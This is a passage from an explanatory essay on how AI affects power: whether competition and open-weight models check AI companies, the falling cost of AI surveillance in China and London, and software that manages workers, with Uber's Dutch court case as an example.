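The main counterargument is that competition and downloadable models limit AI companies' control over users. A company that refuses too many requests or charges too much will lose customers. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but some of its examples are convincing. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that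 builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and lets the communities that made the recordings keep them. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

This reply is strongest for ordinary uses, where a small business that dislikes one company's prices can switch to a model three months older and hardly notice. It is weaker where a short lead matters, as in cybersecurity. Downloadable models are 6–7 months behind there, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and a company with a better hacking model can do a lot of damage in that time.

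Downloadable models also come from a limited number of companies, which could stop releasing them. None of the 16 notable releases Mozilla examined came with full details of its training data, so outsiders can use and modify these models but can't rebuild them. If the releases stopped, people would keep their copies, but those would slowly become outdated.

### Cheaper surveillance

Governments benefit from falling AI prices too. Having an AI model read a million private messages would cost $400, at four hundredths of a cent each. A police officer who spent 20 seconds on each message would need almost three years of full-time work. Repressive governments used to be limited partly by how many people they could pay to watch everyone else.

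There is evidence from China that AI surveillance works as its buyers intend. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023) found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after political unrest. Good weather usually brings out more protesters, but this effect was smaller in places that had already bought more of the technology. Governments can therefore use AI to restrict people's freedom offline as well as online.

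Facial recognition can also protect people. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and credited the system with 962 arrests, including some for violence against women. The force reported ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. That is a tiny share of the faces scanned, but the people who walked past the cameras had little say in being scanned, and the same equipment could identify everyone at a protest.

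### Working for software

Many workers encounter AI as something their employer uses on them. In a survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, published by the OECD in 2025, 90% of the American managers said their company used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, compared with 40% in Japan. Much of this software is simpler than AI. Most managers thought it improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern, such as not being able to follow its logic or not knowing who was responsible for a wrong decision.

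Electronic monitoring doesn't seem to make people work better. Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples of workers and found no improvement in performance and slightly more stress among those who were monitored. Most of those systems were older and cruder than today's, which may be better at telling a slow worker from one with a difficult customer.

Software can also give workers freedom that a human boss wouldn't. Uber's app lets drivers start and stop when they like, so a driver with a sick child can log off without asking anyone. M. Keith Chen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that drivers gained more than twice as much from this arrangement as they would have from less flexible work.

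But Uber's software could also end a driver's work. Several drivers went to court in the Netherlands after Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but in 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that this review was little more than symbolic and ordered the company to explain how it had reached the decisions. The drivers were protected by a European law that restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, but they still had to sue to get an explanation.
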